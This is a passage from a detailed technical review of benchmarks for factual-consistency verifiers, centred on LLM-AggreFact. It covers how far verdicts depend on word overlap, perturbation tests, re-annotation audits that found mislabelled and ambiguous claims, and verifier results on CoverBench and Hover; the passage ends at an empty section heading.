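The order of the six systems on AggreFact-CNN means very little, because their scores span only slightly more than one standard error. On LFQA, the smallest model, nimble-v4, scores 82.7%, while the other five score between 87.9% and 89.2%. That gap is far too large to be noise. The larger nimble-v4-max is 1.7 points better than nimble-v4 on average, and more than half of this comes from LFQA and ClaimVerify, which both contain answers to questions. On the two AggreFact datasets, which contain news summaries, the two models score almost the same. Someone who checks only news summaries may therefore gain little from the larger model.

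GauntletScore leads Reader A by 9.3 points on AggreFact-CNN because it caught twelve more unsupported claims. This lead is probably real, though less certain. Hobbs and Hinson report that GauntletScore was right on 15 claims there that Reader A got wrong. So GauntletScore alone caught at most 15 of the unsupported claims, and Reader A alone caught at most 3. Chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 less than 1% of the time on one dataset, but about 8% of the time on at least one of eleven datasets.

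The difference in strictness between general-purpose and decision models also appears in a second set of claims. Hobbs and Hinson tested 2,992 claims and found that two decision models passed about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones, while the general-purpose model scored about 80% on both measures. This supports the finding about Astra and Jev, this time with results averaged so that every dataset has equal weight. However, Hobbs and Hinson do not name the models, so they may have tested the same products.

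Some datasets are consistently much harder than others. All six current systems score about 60% on ExpertQA and about 90% on Reveal, a difference many times larger than the noise. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B already scored 59.2% on ExpertQA in 2024, so newer verifiers have made almost no progress there.

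## Does word overlap drive the verdicts

Datasets also differ in how closely their claims follow the document's wording, which may help explain why some are so much harder than others. A verifier that relied on shared wording would accept unsupported claims that copy the document and reject supported claims that reword it, so it would do well on datasets with few such claims. Verifiers do make more mistakes on both kinds of claim, but these claims are also harder for other reasons, and experiments that edit claims suggest that the better verifiers respond to more than wording.

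### Measuring word overlap

Godbole and Jia measure overlap with ROUGE-2 precision, the share of a claim's word pairs that also appear in the document:

$$\text{ROUGE-2 precision}=\frac{\text{word pairs in the claim that also appear in the document}}{\text{word pairs in the claim}}$$

Suppose the document is the single sentence "The council approved the budget on Monday after the mayor withdrew her objections." The table compares two seven-word claims, each with six pairs of neighbouring words.

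| Claim | Pairs found in the document | ROUGE-2 precision | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mayor approved the budget on Monday | the mayor, approved the, the budget, budget on, on Monday | 5 of 6 (83%) | Unsupported |
| Councillors passed the spending plan on Monday | on Monday | 1 of 6 (17%) | Supported |

The first claim has the wrong party but otherwise matches the document almost entirely. The second is correct but shares only one pair with the document. A program that accepted every claim with more than 50% overlap would get both wrong.

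### Verdicts at high and low overlap

Godbole and Jia sorted their fourteen datasets into five groups by task: summaries, LLM responses, Wikipedia sentences, long-form answers, and text written from business data. Within each group, they divided the claims into five bins by ROUGE-2 precision and computed the TPR and TNR of their five verifiers in each bin.

The verifiers caught fewer unsupported claims when word overlap was high. This trend was especially strong for summaries and long-form answers, where they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with high overlap. When overlap was low, all five verifiers rejected more supported claims. A chatbot that explains a document in its own words may therefore score worse than one that copies sentences, even if both are accurate.

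Comparing claims within a task rules out differences between tasks, such as news summaries and Wikipedia sentences, as the cause of the pattern. But three of the five groups mix several datasets. The summary group includes AggreFact-CNN, where GPT-4 Turbo catches 29% of the unsupported claims, and AggreFact-XSum, where it catches 79%. If the summaries in AggreFact-CNN copy more of the article, the high-overlap bins contain more claims from the harder dataset. The Wikipedia and business-data groups avoid this problem because each contains a single dataset, but the trend is strongest in two of the mixed groups.

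Unsupported claims with high overlap also tend to contain different errors from those with low overlap. A claim that copies most of a sentence can be wrong only in a detail, while a claim with almost no overlap may concern a subject the document never mentions. LFQA, a dataset of long-form answers, contains many claims of the second kind. Its annotators rejected 79% of the claims that GPT-3.5 apparently wrote without the documents, but only 18% of those it wrote with them. Wrong details are probably harder for any reader to spot, so the pattern could arise even if shared wording did not itself affect the verifiers' verdicts.

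Some of the apparent mistakes may be labeling errors. Godbole and Jia acknowledge that their analysis assumes accurate annotations. Annotators can overlook a wrong detail in a copied sentence or disagree about whether a loosely worded claim follows from the document.

Rao and Callison-Burch also link mistakes to overlap. They sorted the errors of their own small verifier by type and found that the most common on LLM-AggreFact was accepting a claim because it resembled the document, which happened in 5.3% of all examples. They inferred this cause from the errors and did not test whether changing the wording changed the verdict, so their figure, like the bins, shows that overlap is associated with mistakes but not that it causes them.

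Average word overlap also varies between datasets outside LLM-AggreFact. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) measures it with Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that a claim and its evidence share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The mean is 0.122 for Climate-FEVER and 0.047 for ClimateCheck, which pairs informal claims with scientific abstracts. If verifiers do rely on word overlap, replacing one of these datasets with the other would change their scores even if both required the same reasoning.

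### Splitting long documents

Document length matters partly because some verifiers can't read a long document at once and have to check the claim against one piece at a time. Godbole and Jia simulated this by giving Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B the same documents in full and in pieces of about 500 words. Splitting made the verifier reject more supported claims, especially in WiCE, but also catch more unsupported ones, so the effect on balanced accuracy varies.

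| Source dataset | Unsupported claims caught, full document | Unsupported claims caught, pieces | Balanced accuracy, full document | Balanced accuracy, pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | 86.3% | 90.2% | 85.3% | 77.3% |
| RAGTruth (Yelp data) | 82.4% | 85.3% | 81.6% | 78.7% |
| TofuEval-MeetB | 63.7% | 69.6% | 77.1% | 75.8% |
| TofuEval-MediaS | 52.5% | 60.2% | 72.1% | 72.0% |
| AggreFact-CNN | 30.5% | 40.7% | 62.3% | 64.5% |

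On AggreFact-CNN, splitting the articles raises the score. The verifier is too lenient on that dataset, and splitting makes it stricter, which helps even though it has less text to work with. The average over all fourteen datasets falls by only 0.8 points, from 76.7% to 75.9%. WiCE accounts for almost three quarters of that net drop, so splitting would look nearly harmless on a benchmark without it.

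Godbole and Jia then used word overlap to find the claims that splitting is most likely to affect. For each claim, they subtracted its highest ROUGE-2 precision against any single piece from its precision against the full document. If the full document contains eight of a claim's ten word pairs and the best piece contains five, the difference is 0.3, so the claim probably draws on more than one piece. Among claims with a difference above zero, splitting changed more than 10% of verdicts from supported to unsupported on eight of eleven datasets. The opposite change consistently affected less than 5%. Among claims with no difference, less than 10% of verdicts changed on nine of the eleven datasets.

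The measure is rough, because a common word pair such as "of the" can be missing from the best piece without affecting the evidence. But both runs use the same verifier and claims, so splitting must cause the changes, apart from some noise in the verdicts.

Splitting documents may also explain part of the difference between verifiers. MiniCheck-FT5, which has to split documents, rejects 48.7% of the supported claims in WiCE, 33 points more than Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B with full documents. Splitting raises Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's rejection rate by 20 points, so it could account for more than half of the gap. Someone who checks only short documents would not see this part of the gap.

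### Predicting the labels from surface features

If simple features of the wording predict the human labels, a verifier can score well without much understanding. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, from 2024, tested this with a small neural network that received only six features of each summary or claim and its document:

- the overlap in word pairs;
- the share of names and other entities that also appear in the document;
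- the similarity of the sentences according to an older language model, BERT;
- the share of new words;
- the share of new sentences;
- the ratio of the document's length to the summary's.

Ramprasad and Wallace trained the network on human labels, mostly for news summaries, and tested it on other datasets, including nine from LLM-AggreFact. They compared it with six methods that check a text against a document. They measured AUC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen supported text above a randomly chosen unsupported one (0.5 for guessing).

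The network did about as well as three of the older methods (QuestEval, SummaC-Conv and UniEval) on documents and on summaries written to answer a query, and better than them on dialogue. It did worse than AlignScore, MiniCheck and a prompted GPT-4. A method can therefore score respectably on these datasets without interpreting meaning, but the best verifiers of the time used information that the six features lack.

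BERT's similarity score can recognize some paraphrases, so the network is less shallow than a pure word count. The network also learned from human labels, whereas MiniCheck trained largely on synthetic data. The network's success shows that its inputs correlate with the labels, and Ramprasad and Wallace stress that the other methods only "might" rely on such cues.

They also trained the network to predict each method's scores instead of the human labels. The predictions correlated moderately to strongly with the actual scores, most weakly for UniEval and the GPT-4 prompt. The network could also predict a perfect verifier's scores to some extent, because those scores would match the labels, so these correlations still aren't evidence that the methods rely on wording.

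### Editing the claims

Changing the wording while keeping the meaning is a more direct test, because any change in the score must come from the edit. Ramprasad and Wallace started with summaries that contain errors, each paired with a version that people had corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had a language model rewrite the faulty summaries without correcting them, for instance by paraphrasing, reordering sentences, replacing words with synonyms or adding an irrelevant sentence from the document.

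The added sentence is the most useful edit for studying overlap. It usually increases the wording the summary shares with the document but leaves the original error in place, so the summary is still unsupported. Most methods' scores still rose, often by as much as they did for a real correction. Scores from QuestEval and SummaC-Conv rose the most, and QuestEval's did not respond to the corrections at all.

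Adding a copied sentence also raised the scores from MiniCheck and the GPT-4 prompt, but a correction raised them more. A correction can also increase overlap. Changing "mayor" to "council" in the earlier example lifts ROUGE-2 precision from 83% to 100%. But adding a whole copied sentence would normally increase overlap more than changing a few words, so overlap alone is unlikely to explain why these two methods responded more to the corrections.

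Other edits also moved the scores. All six methods gave lower scores when the rewritten summary expressed the same meaning with negations, and MiniCheck was among the most sensitive. Appending a phrase with no factual content, such as "the document discusses", raised the scores of four methods, including MiniCheck, typically by 0.1 to 0.15. In one example that Ramprasad and Wallace chose as an illustration, such a phrase raised MiniCheck's score for a claim about water from 0.005 to 0.49, but the verdict at the usual threshold of 0.5 would still be "unsupported". Average changes in scores therefore don't show how many verdicts would change.

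Some of the rewrites may have changed the meaning. Ramprasad and Wallace checked only some of them, and a rewrite that introduced a new error would deserve a lower score. The added sentence is less of a concern because it comes from the document.

*FACTEVAL* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) tested much smaller edits on claims from FEVER, a large dataset based on Wikipedia. It altered the claims in 16 ways, from replacing adjectives with synonyms to swapping letters, and left the evidence unchanged. The models had to choose between supported, refuted and not enough information, so guessing is right about a third of the time. The table gives accuracy for three general-purpose models prompted without examples, and for a BERT model trained on FEVER.

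| Claim wording | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.4% | 72.7% | 77.4% | 94.0% |
| Contractions expanded | 47.3% | 70.4% | 75.9% | 81.8% |
| Adjectives replaced with synonyms | 46.8% | 69.7% | 74.3% | 81.4% |
| Letters swapped | 39.1% | 65.7% | 70.4% | 71.9% |
| Words in random order | 35.7% | 60.3% | 65.0% | 73.2% |
| Half the letters replaced with lookalikes | 37.5% | 46.6% | 50.9% | 48.7% |

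The accuracy drop measured for synonyms is probably larger than their real effect. Expanding contractions, such as "didn't" to "did not", should affect few claims, but it lowers accuracy by 12 points for BERT and 10 for Llama. Something other than the intended edit may have changed the claims, or the edited set may contain different claims from the original one. Replacing adjectives with synonyms lowers accuracy by only 0.5 to 1.6 points more than expanding contractions does. It also changes little of a claim's wording and doesn't always preserve the meaning. In one of the paper's examples, it changes the film title *A Good Day to Die Hard* to "A nice Day to Die Hard".

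Shuffling the words lowers accuracy by 9 to 12 points more than expanding contractions does. A model that only counted shared words would be unaffected, because every word is still there. The models must therefore use word order, which is appropriate because order often determines who did what. However, shuffling would also affect a model that counted shared pairs of adjacent words, so this edit can't distinguish understanding from slightly more sophisticated matching.

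Replacing letters breaks the match between words, but it also makes the text hard for a model to process. When half the letters were replaced, BERT lost 48% of its accuracy, compared with 17% after training on claims with the same kinds of edits. Unfamiliar spelling therefore probably explains much of the original loss.

All 16 edits in *FACTEVAL* are meant to preserve the label, so none of them keeps the wording and changes the meaning. *FACTEVAL* therefore can't show whether verifiers pass unsupported claims because those claims copy the document's wording. All the models in both editing studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the effects may be much larger or smaller in current verifiers.

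### When the benchmark reveals the answer

How a benchmark is built can also make detectors look better than they are. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) used six datasets to test 22 methods for detecting false or unsupported output. Most of these methods look for signs of an error in a model's internal states while it processes or writes an answer, so they are not verifiers.

In four of the datasets, the prompt contains both the correct answer and a false one. As a control, Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a simple measure of text similarity between the two answers, which did not draw on the model's internal states. It reached an AUC of 0.98 on HaluEval, where the false answers are machine-generated. Their detector, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on the same dataset but only 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely. DRIFT's high score on HaluEval therefore seems to come mostly from how the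 dataset presents the answers.

The paper's other figures are less reliable because its tables and text disagree. According to the text, every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the main table lists one method at 0.78 and another at 0.39. The control's AUC on HaluBench, a dataset of freely written answers, is about 0.50 in one place and 0.77 in another. DRIFT's HaluEval score also differs between tables (0.96 and 0.91), but both values are far above 0.62.

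LLM-AggreFact excludes HaluEval and other datasets with planted errors. *PARALLAX* supports that decision, although it is not direct evidence about verifiers on LLM-AggreFact. A model asked to write false answers may leave traces in their wording, and a detector can learn to recognise those traces instead of the errors. Naturally occurring claims reduce this risk, but their labels can still correlate with surface features, as the small network's results show.

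### When overlap is good evidence

Relying on word overlap can be reasonable when the verdict is unclear, because a claim that repeats the document's names, numbers and phrases is more likely to be supported than one that shares nothing with it.

Suppose 95% of the claims with high overlap are supported, but only 50% of those with low overlap. A verifier reads a claim for meaning and finds signs of an error that are twice as common in unsupported claims as in supported ones. Combining these signs with the overlap gives:

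$$P(\text{supported}\mid\text{high overlap})=\frac{0.95\times1}{0.95\times1+0.05\times2}\approx 90\%$$

$$P(\text{supported}\mid\text{low overlap})=\frac{0.50\times1}{0.50\times1+0.50\times2}\approx 33\%$$

To maximize its accuracy, the verifier should accept the first claim and reject the second. It would then accept many of the unsupported claims that copy the document and reject many of the supported claims that reword it. Godbole and Jia found this pattern, and here it results from a reasonable use of the evidence.

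Word overlap can mislead a verifier when the mix of claims changes. If only half of the claims with high overlap were supported, the same signs of an error would make rejection the better choice. A verifier trained on accurate summaries to accept copied wording would then accept too many erroneous claims. Balanced accuracy also penalises this bias when few claims are unsupported.

Overlap is also a poor substitute for reading the document when the evidence is clear. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), a study of biomedical claims, uses word overlap to detect copied, empty or plainly irrelevant evidence, but not to rank systems by accuracy. Overlap can't distinguish a faithful paraphrase from a false sentence that uses the same terms, such as the claim in the earlier example that the mayor approved the budget.

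A better test would give a verifier two edited versions of each supported claim. One would change a single detail and keep nearly all the wording, and the other would keep the meaning in entirely new words. A verifier that relies on meaning should reject the first and accept the second. Running this test separately on each source dataset would show where reliance on word overlap causes mistakes, and would distinguish them from mistakes caused by the difficulty of the original claims.

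## Re-annotation: how far the labels themselves differ in quality

Comparisons between verifiers normally assume that the human labels are correct. A verifier loses credit for a correct verdict when the label is wrong, so a dataset with many wrong labels looks harder than it is. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) re-examined labels from all eleven source datasets of LLM-AggreFact and three other datasets. They judged 6.7% of 1,749 sampled labels wrong and another 9.1% ambiguous, with large differences between datasets. Most of these doubtful labels marked claims as "unsupported". Later audits instead found errors that annotators had missed in text they accepted.

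### How the audit worked

The three extra datasets are SciFact (scientific claims), Hover (claims that draw on several Wikipedia articles) and CoverBench (claims about complex material such as tables). Seo and colleagues first used a language model, Llama 3.1 405B, to classify each claim without its document, and discarded the roughly 42% it labelled too vague or subjective to check. They then compared the wording of claims and documents, and removed another 3% of claims that nearly copied the document. They aimed for 100 claims from most datasets and 300 each from Hover and CoverBench, half of them supported and half unsupported.

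Four LLMs (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) then judged the 1,749 claims and wrote out their reasoning. For 40% of the claims, at least one LLM disagreed with the human label. Three LLM judges, all based on GPT-4o-mini, screened the reasoning behind these disagreements. One checked whether it covered every part of the claim, another whether it fitted the verdict, and the third whether each step was sound. Only 344 claims had reasoning that passed all three checks.

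Five of the paper's authors examined these 344 claims, with two assigned to each. They judged whether the LLM's reasoning was correct and whether any point was debatable. A claim counted as mislabelled if both found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable, and as a model error if both found the reasoning incorrect and nothing debatable. All other claims counted as ambiguous. They found 117 mislabelled claims, 159 ambiguous ones and 68 model errors, so the original label clearly held up for only about a fifth of these claims.

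Seo and colleagues released the ambiguous claims as GrayFacts and the other 1,590, with corrected labels, as ClearFacts.

The first filter removed far more claims from some datasets than from others. In a separate test on 100 random claims from each, it kept 94 from Reveal but only 37 from ExpertQA, 32 from LFQA, 29 from each part of TofuEval and 15 from RAGTruth. A discarded claim may still have a correct label. For example, one from RAGTruth gives a star rating for "it", which is unclear on its own but may be easy to check if the document shows which business "it" is. The audit therefore covers an unusual minority of RAGTruth's claims and can't show how good the labels on the rest are.

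### Doubtful labels by dataset

The table gives the number of claims with each label before and after the audit. The last column is the net fall in unsupported claims. The share of "unsupported" labels that failed the audit could be higher, because the net figure also includes corrections from "supported" to "unsupported".

| Source dataset | Supported | Unsupported | Ambiguous | Net loss of unsupported claims |
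|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 47 → 62 | 47 → 21 | 12 | 55% |
| ExpertQA | 50 → 57 | 50 → 29 | 14 | 42% |
| TofuEval-MediaS | 50 → 56 | 50 → 31 | 13 | 38% |
| TofuEval-MeetB | 50 → 56 | 50 → 33 | 11 | 34% |
| ClaimVerify | 50 → 57 | 50 → 35 | 8 | 30% |
| CoverBench | 134 → 139 | 131 → 99 | 27 | 24% |
| LFQA | 50 → 49 | 50 → 41 | 10 | 18% |
| Reveal | 50 → 48 | 50 → 42 | 10 | 16% |
| RAGTruth | 50 → 50 | 50 → 43 | 7 | 14% |
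| WiCE | 50 → 46 | 50 → 44 | 10 | 12% |
| Hover | 150 → 148 | 150 → 133 | 19 | 11% |
| FactCheck-GPT | 50 → 46 | 50 → 46 | 8 | 8% |
| AggreFact-XSum | 50 → 42 | 50 → 49 | 9 | 2% |
| SciFact | 45 → 42 | 45 → 47 | 1 | none |

One of the figures for AggreFact-CNN must be off by one, because its claim count changes from 94 to 95. Each dataset has about 50 unsupported claims, so the percentages have margins of error of up to 14 points either way. The order of neighbouring rows could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between AggreFact-CNN and FactCheck-GPT is far too large for that.

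A low score on AggreFact-CNN may therefore be partly due to errors in its labels. A verifier that agreed with every corrected label would still appear to miss at least 14 of the 47 claims originally labelled unsupported, so its balanced accuracy on the original labels could not exceed about 85%. If all 12 ambiguous claims were also originally labelled unsupported and the verifier accepted them, it would score only 72%. The best current verifiers score between 64% and 68% on the full test set.

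The same calculation for ExpertQA gives 93% and 79%, well above the roughly 60% that current verifiers score. Wrong labels on claims like the audited ones therefore can't fully explain ExpertQA's low scores, although the filter removed most of its claims before anyone checked their labels. ExpertQA still looks harder than Reveal after cleaning, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 getting a macro F1 of 83.8 on ExpertQA and 95.5 on Reveal.

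Doubtful labels also weaken comparisons that depend on a few claims, such as GauntletScore's lead over Reader A on AggreFact-CNN. If the 57 unsupported test claims in that dataset are like the audited ones, about 31 have a wrong or ambiguous label. Part of GauntletScore's lead may then come from matching labels that a second reader would reject.

### What makes a claim ambiguous

One ambiguous example from AggreFact-CNN depends on whether "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club. The Red Devils are Manchester United, so the LLM accepted the claim, but an annotator who didn't know the nickname could reasonably have rejected it. Seo and colleagues classify this mainly as a gap in knowledge, but the context is also incomplete, because readers must work out which United the text means.

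They distinguish four kinds of ambiguity, and 2.5% of the claims fit none of them.

| Kind | Share of ambiguous claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The document refers only to "Richardson", and the claim names Terry Richardson |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A company calls its tweet a joke that was not meant to offend, and the claim describes this as an apology |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The document lists a phonetic symbol, and the claim mentions the Spanish letter ñ, which has that sound |
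| Numerical | 10.1% | The document gives an average weight of 197.9 pounds, and the claim says "around 198" |

A claim went into the ambiguous set if even one annotator saw a debatable point, so some of the doubts are trivial and others are serious. Few readers would dispute that 197.9 is around 198, but careful readers could disagree about the tweet.

The boundary between "ambiguous" and "mislabelled" also depends on who checks the claims. The two annotators initially agreed on only 52.4% of them. They then reviewed many of the disagreements to remove simple mistakes, but another pair might well have sorted the claims differently. The distinction affects the results because the audit removes ambiguous claims but keeps mislabelled ones and flips their labels.

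### How cleaning changed the rankings

Seo and colleagues ranked nine models before and after cleaning, leaving out the four LLMs that had flagged the labels. The next table gives macro F1 for the top five, with ranks in brackets. The leaderboard lists MiniCheck 7B as Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. All five models are now old, but the comparison still shows how much the labels matter.

| Model | All 14 datasets, original labels | All 14 datasets, cleaned | LLM-AggreFact sources, original labels | LLM-AggreFact sources, cleaned | Ambiguous claims |
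|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 82.7 | 88.1 | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 81.6 | 86.7 | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 77.3 | 85.4 | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 76.4 | 84.3 | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 74.4 | 81.7 | 11.1 |

MiniCheck falls from second to fifth. Its initial lead over o1 was 0.7 points, which is within the noise for a sample of this size, but afterwards it trails by 4.2 points. Removing the ambiguous claims accounts for roughly 2 points of this change, because they make up 9% of the sample and MiniCheck scores 21.5 points higher on them than o1. The corrected labels account for most of the rest.

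On the eleven LLM-AggreFact sources alone, MiniCheck ranks second both before and after cleaning. Its lead over o1 shrinks from 4.3 points to 1.3, which could be chance. Its fall to fifth place overall therefore depends on the mix of datasets as well as label quality, because the overall score includes Hover and CoverBench, where claims often need several steps of reasoning and MiniCheck does much worse. Another table in the paper gives MiniCheck 82.0 on the eleven sources instead of the 86.7 used here, but its scores on the individual datasets fit 86.7 much better.

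### Whether a verifier can gain by matching conventions

Seo and colleagues suggest that models score so low on GrayFacts because the source datasets use different conventions for labeling unclear cases. For example, a claim that names "Terry Richardson" when the document gives only the surname might be labeled supported in one dataset and unsupported in another. A verifier that followed each dataset's convention could score higher without being any better at checking claims. Following each convention is possible in principle, since the datasets' texts are different enough to tell apart easily.

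However, the scores on GrayFacts are weak evidence for this explanation. A claim entered the set only if at least one of the four flagging LLMs disagreed with its original label, and the models were then scored against those same labels. Any model that judges claims similarly to those four will score badly, whether or not the datasets follow different conventions.

Strictness also explains why MiniCheck beats o1. By the paper's figures, o1 accepts 136 of the 159 ambiguous claims and rejects 23. If $S$ of the claims were originally labelled supported, at least $S-23$ of o1's acceptances must match the label. A macro F1 of 9.4 means that its F1 on supported claims is at most 18.8%, so:

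$$\frac{2(S-23)}{136+S}\le 0.188\quad\Rightarrow\quad S\le 39$$

At least 120 of the 159 claims were therefore originally labelled unsupported, and rejecting more claims raises the score. MiniCheck and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two highest scorers, each accept only 56% of the claims. A program that rejected every claim would score at least 43, well above MiniCheck's 30.9. MiniCheck was also trained only on synthetic examples and ANLI, a general collection of inference problems, so it had no obvious way to learn the conventions of individual datasets.

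Changing o1's prompt moved it from behind MiniCheck to ahead of it on the LLM-AggreFact sources, while cleaning the labels did not change their order. The prompt that produced o1's score of 9.4 instructed it to accept a claim if the document strongly implies it. A second prompt had nine worked examples and a stricter rule that any missing information makes a claim unsupported. With the second prompt, o1 accepted about 60% of the ambiguous claims instead of 86%, and its score on the LLM-AggreFact sources rose to 84.6 on the original labels and 90.9 on the cleaned ones, ahead of MiniCheck on both.

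A verifier trained on claims from the same source datasets could still benefit from their labeling conventions. Comparing its verdicts on similar ambiguous claims from different datasets would test this directly, but GrayFacts is too small, with only 7 to 14 claims from each LLM-AggreFact source.

### Errors that the audit could miss

The annotators checked a label only if at least one of four LLMs disputed it and the LLM's reasoning passed a screening. They left 1,405 of the 1,749 labels unchecked, including about 350 that an LLM had disputed. If MiniCheck correctly disputed a label that all four LLMs accepted, the label stayed wrong and MiniCheck's correct verdict counted as an error. Every correction moved a label towards the verdict of at least one of the four. Leaving them out of the ranking reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because o1 comes from the same developer as o3-mini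 and GPT-4o and may share many of their judgments.

The annotators also read the LLM's reasoning before deciding, and their instructions encouraged them to consult ChatGPT, though not to trust it fully. A persuasive argument for accepting a claim could have influenced them. The test would have been stronger if they had first labeled the claims without seeing any model's answer.

A later check found errors of the kind that this procedure misses. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) tests a method that splits a claim into small parts and verifies each one. Liu and colleagues examined 50 claims that ClearFacts labels as supported. An LLM had accepted these claims when it judged each one as a whole, but their method had rejected them. In 23 cases they found the claim itself flawed, for instance because it overstated the evidence or added an unsupported detail. Such flaws were especially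 common in the claims from LLM-AggreFact. In another 20 cases, their method had been too strict. The 23 cases don't give an overall error rate, because Liu and colleagues looked only at disagreements. They also had an interest in finding their own method right.

Their other results also suggest that ClearFacts may label too many claims as supported. Five newer LLMs, judging whole claims, rejected 19% to 27% of those labelled supported but accepted only 2% to 6% of those labelled unsupported. Overly strict models would produce the same pattern, so these figures alone don't show whether the labels or the models are wrong.

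Seo and colleagues warn against applying their figure of 16% doubtful labels to the full benchmark, because they filtered the claims, balanced the labels and did not check every example. Balancing especially affects RAGTruth, where about 8% of test claims are labelled unsupported, compared with half of the audited ones. Balancing gives wrong "unsupported" labels more weight and makes it harder to find errors that annotators overlooked. If 3% of the RAGTruth claims labelled supported contained an overlooked error, a sample of 50 of those claims would include one or two. The full test set would include about 450, compared with 1,269 claims now labelled unsupported.

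### Errors that annotators overlooked

Two re-annotations of RAGTruth suggest that its original labels missed many errors. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier one, RAGTruth++, in which two annotators independently reviewed 408 answers. The number of marked errors rose from 86 to 865.

Yu and colleagues then re-annotated 2,675 answers. An LLM flagged 1,546 answers on which its judgment differed from the original annotation, and two authors reviewed each one. They found at least one error in 676 answers that previously had none marked, and the number of answers with errors rose to 1.68 times the original figure.

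Some of the newly marked errors are small but clear. One document reports 100 sick people, of whom 95 were passengers and five were crew, but the answer says 100 passengers and five crew. Another answer changes "Joe Doe" to "John Doe". Whether other passages count as errors depends more on how strictly one reads the document. Unsupported generalisations make up 39% of the newly marked passages, and inferences presented as facts make up 18%.

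The two audits used similar procedures, in which an LLM flagged disagreements and the researchers settled them, but they mostly changed labels in opposite directions. This is probably partly because their standards differed. The LLMs that flagged labels for Seo and colleagues could count a claim as supported if the document strongly implied it, whereas Yu and colleagues required explicit support. Yu and colleagues also checked complete answers, which contain more places for an error than a single claim, and did not first discard claims that were unclear on their own.

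When annotators miss an error and label a faulty claim "supported", a verifier that rejects the claim is marked as raising a false alarm. This makes strict verifiers look worse than they are. Some of GPT-4 Turbo's many apparent false alarms on RAGTruth's question-answering subset may be errors that the annotators missed. Correcting the labels could therefore raise the TPR of strict verifiers more than that of lenient ones, whereas removing doubtful "unsupported" labels helps lenient verifiers more.

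*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) found similar omissions in DeFacto, a set of annotated summaries outside LLM-AggreFact. An LLM listed as many possible errors as it could, and annotators then decided which were real. Of 500 summaries originally labelled consistent with their source, 128 contained errors. The annotators couldn't decide on another 88, which left 284 that were clearly consistent. The number of marked errors in the data rose by 31%.

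Part of the increase may reflect a strict convention. Peisakhovsky and colleagues count a person's first name as an error if the source gives only the surname, the kind of case Seo and colleagues call ambiguous. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses another convention, in which annotators could label a sentence "supplementary" instead of "supported" or "not mentioned", and supplementary sentences count as faithful to the source.

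Even with a fixed convention, people make many mistakes on long documents. After two rounds of training, the annotators for *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* were individually correct about 77% of the time, and correct 89% of the time when two of them agreed. If a dataset with two possible labels used one such annotator per claim, a perfect verifier would match only about 77% of its labels.

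## Tests on kinds of claim the benchmark lacks

The average on LLM-AggreFact predicts fairly well how general-purpose models rank on claims about tables and other complex material, which are unlike those in the benchmark. It doesn't reflect the general ability of the specialised verifier MiniCheck 7B, which narrowly beats OpenAI's o1 on claims from the benchmark's sources but trails it by 22 points on the complex ones.

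### Tables and multi-step claims

Seo and colleagues also scored verifiers separately on the three datasets they had added to the LLM-AggreFact sources: SciFact (scientific claims), Hover (multi-step claims) and CoverBench. Jacovi, Ambar and colleagues (2024) assembled CoverBench from older collections whose claims require complex reasoning, often about long inputs such as financial tables.

The paper's main text and appendix have different macro F1 scores for MiniCheck and o1, and the table includes both. The appendix also has scores for o1 without worked examples in its prompt.

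| Claims from | MiniCheck, main text | o1 with examples, main text | MiniCheck, appendix | o1 with examples, appendix | o1 without examples, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact sources | 82.0 | 85.4 | 86.7 | 90.9 | 85.4 |
| CoverBench | 59.3 | 75.1 | 60.0 | 78.5 | 81.9 |
| Hover | 74.9 | 85.3 | 76.8 | 87.9 | 84.6 |

The appendix is probably right. Its scores, weighted by number of claims, average to the paper's overall results (88.7 for o1 with examples and 81.2 for MiniCheck), while the main text's scores would average only about 84 and 78. In both versions, o1 with examples leads MiniCheck by 3 or 4 points on the benchmark's sources, 10 or 11 on Hover and 16 to 18 on CoverBench. With 281 Hover claims and 238 CoverBench claims, the gaps on those two datasets are well beyond chance.

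Scores on CoverBench are low partly because Jacovi and colleagues selected hard examples and created unsupported claims where the original data had none. LLM-AggreFact excludes planted errors of this kind. A verifier's drop in score from LLM-AggreFact to CoverBench is therefore not very informative by itself. The difference between the two verifiers' scores is more informative because both checked the same claims.

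MiniCheck's difficulty could come from the tables or from the number of steps. The results on Hover suggest that steps matter, since Hover's evidence is ordinary text. *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* (2026), a paper on a fact-checking system, lists an older model that scores 63.6 on Hover's two-step claims and 52.4 on its four-step claims. The systems compared in the paper must also find the articles, so part of that drop may come from the search.

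*When Verification Fails* (2026) argues that a verifier can reject most unsupported claims in existing benchmarks by checking only their most prominent detail, because that is where the error lies. When a claim has several conditions and the most prominent one is correct but another is wrong, models accept the claim too often.

### How well the benchmark score predicts the others

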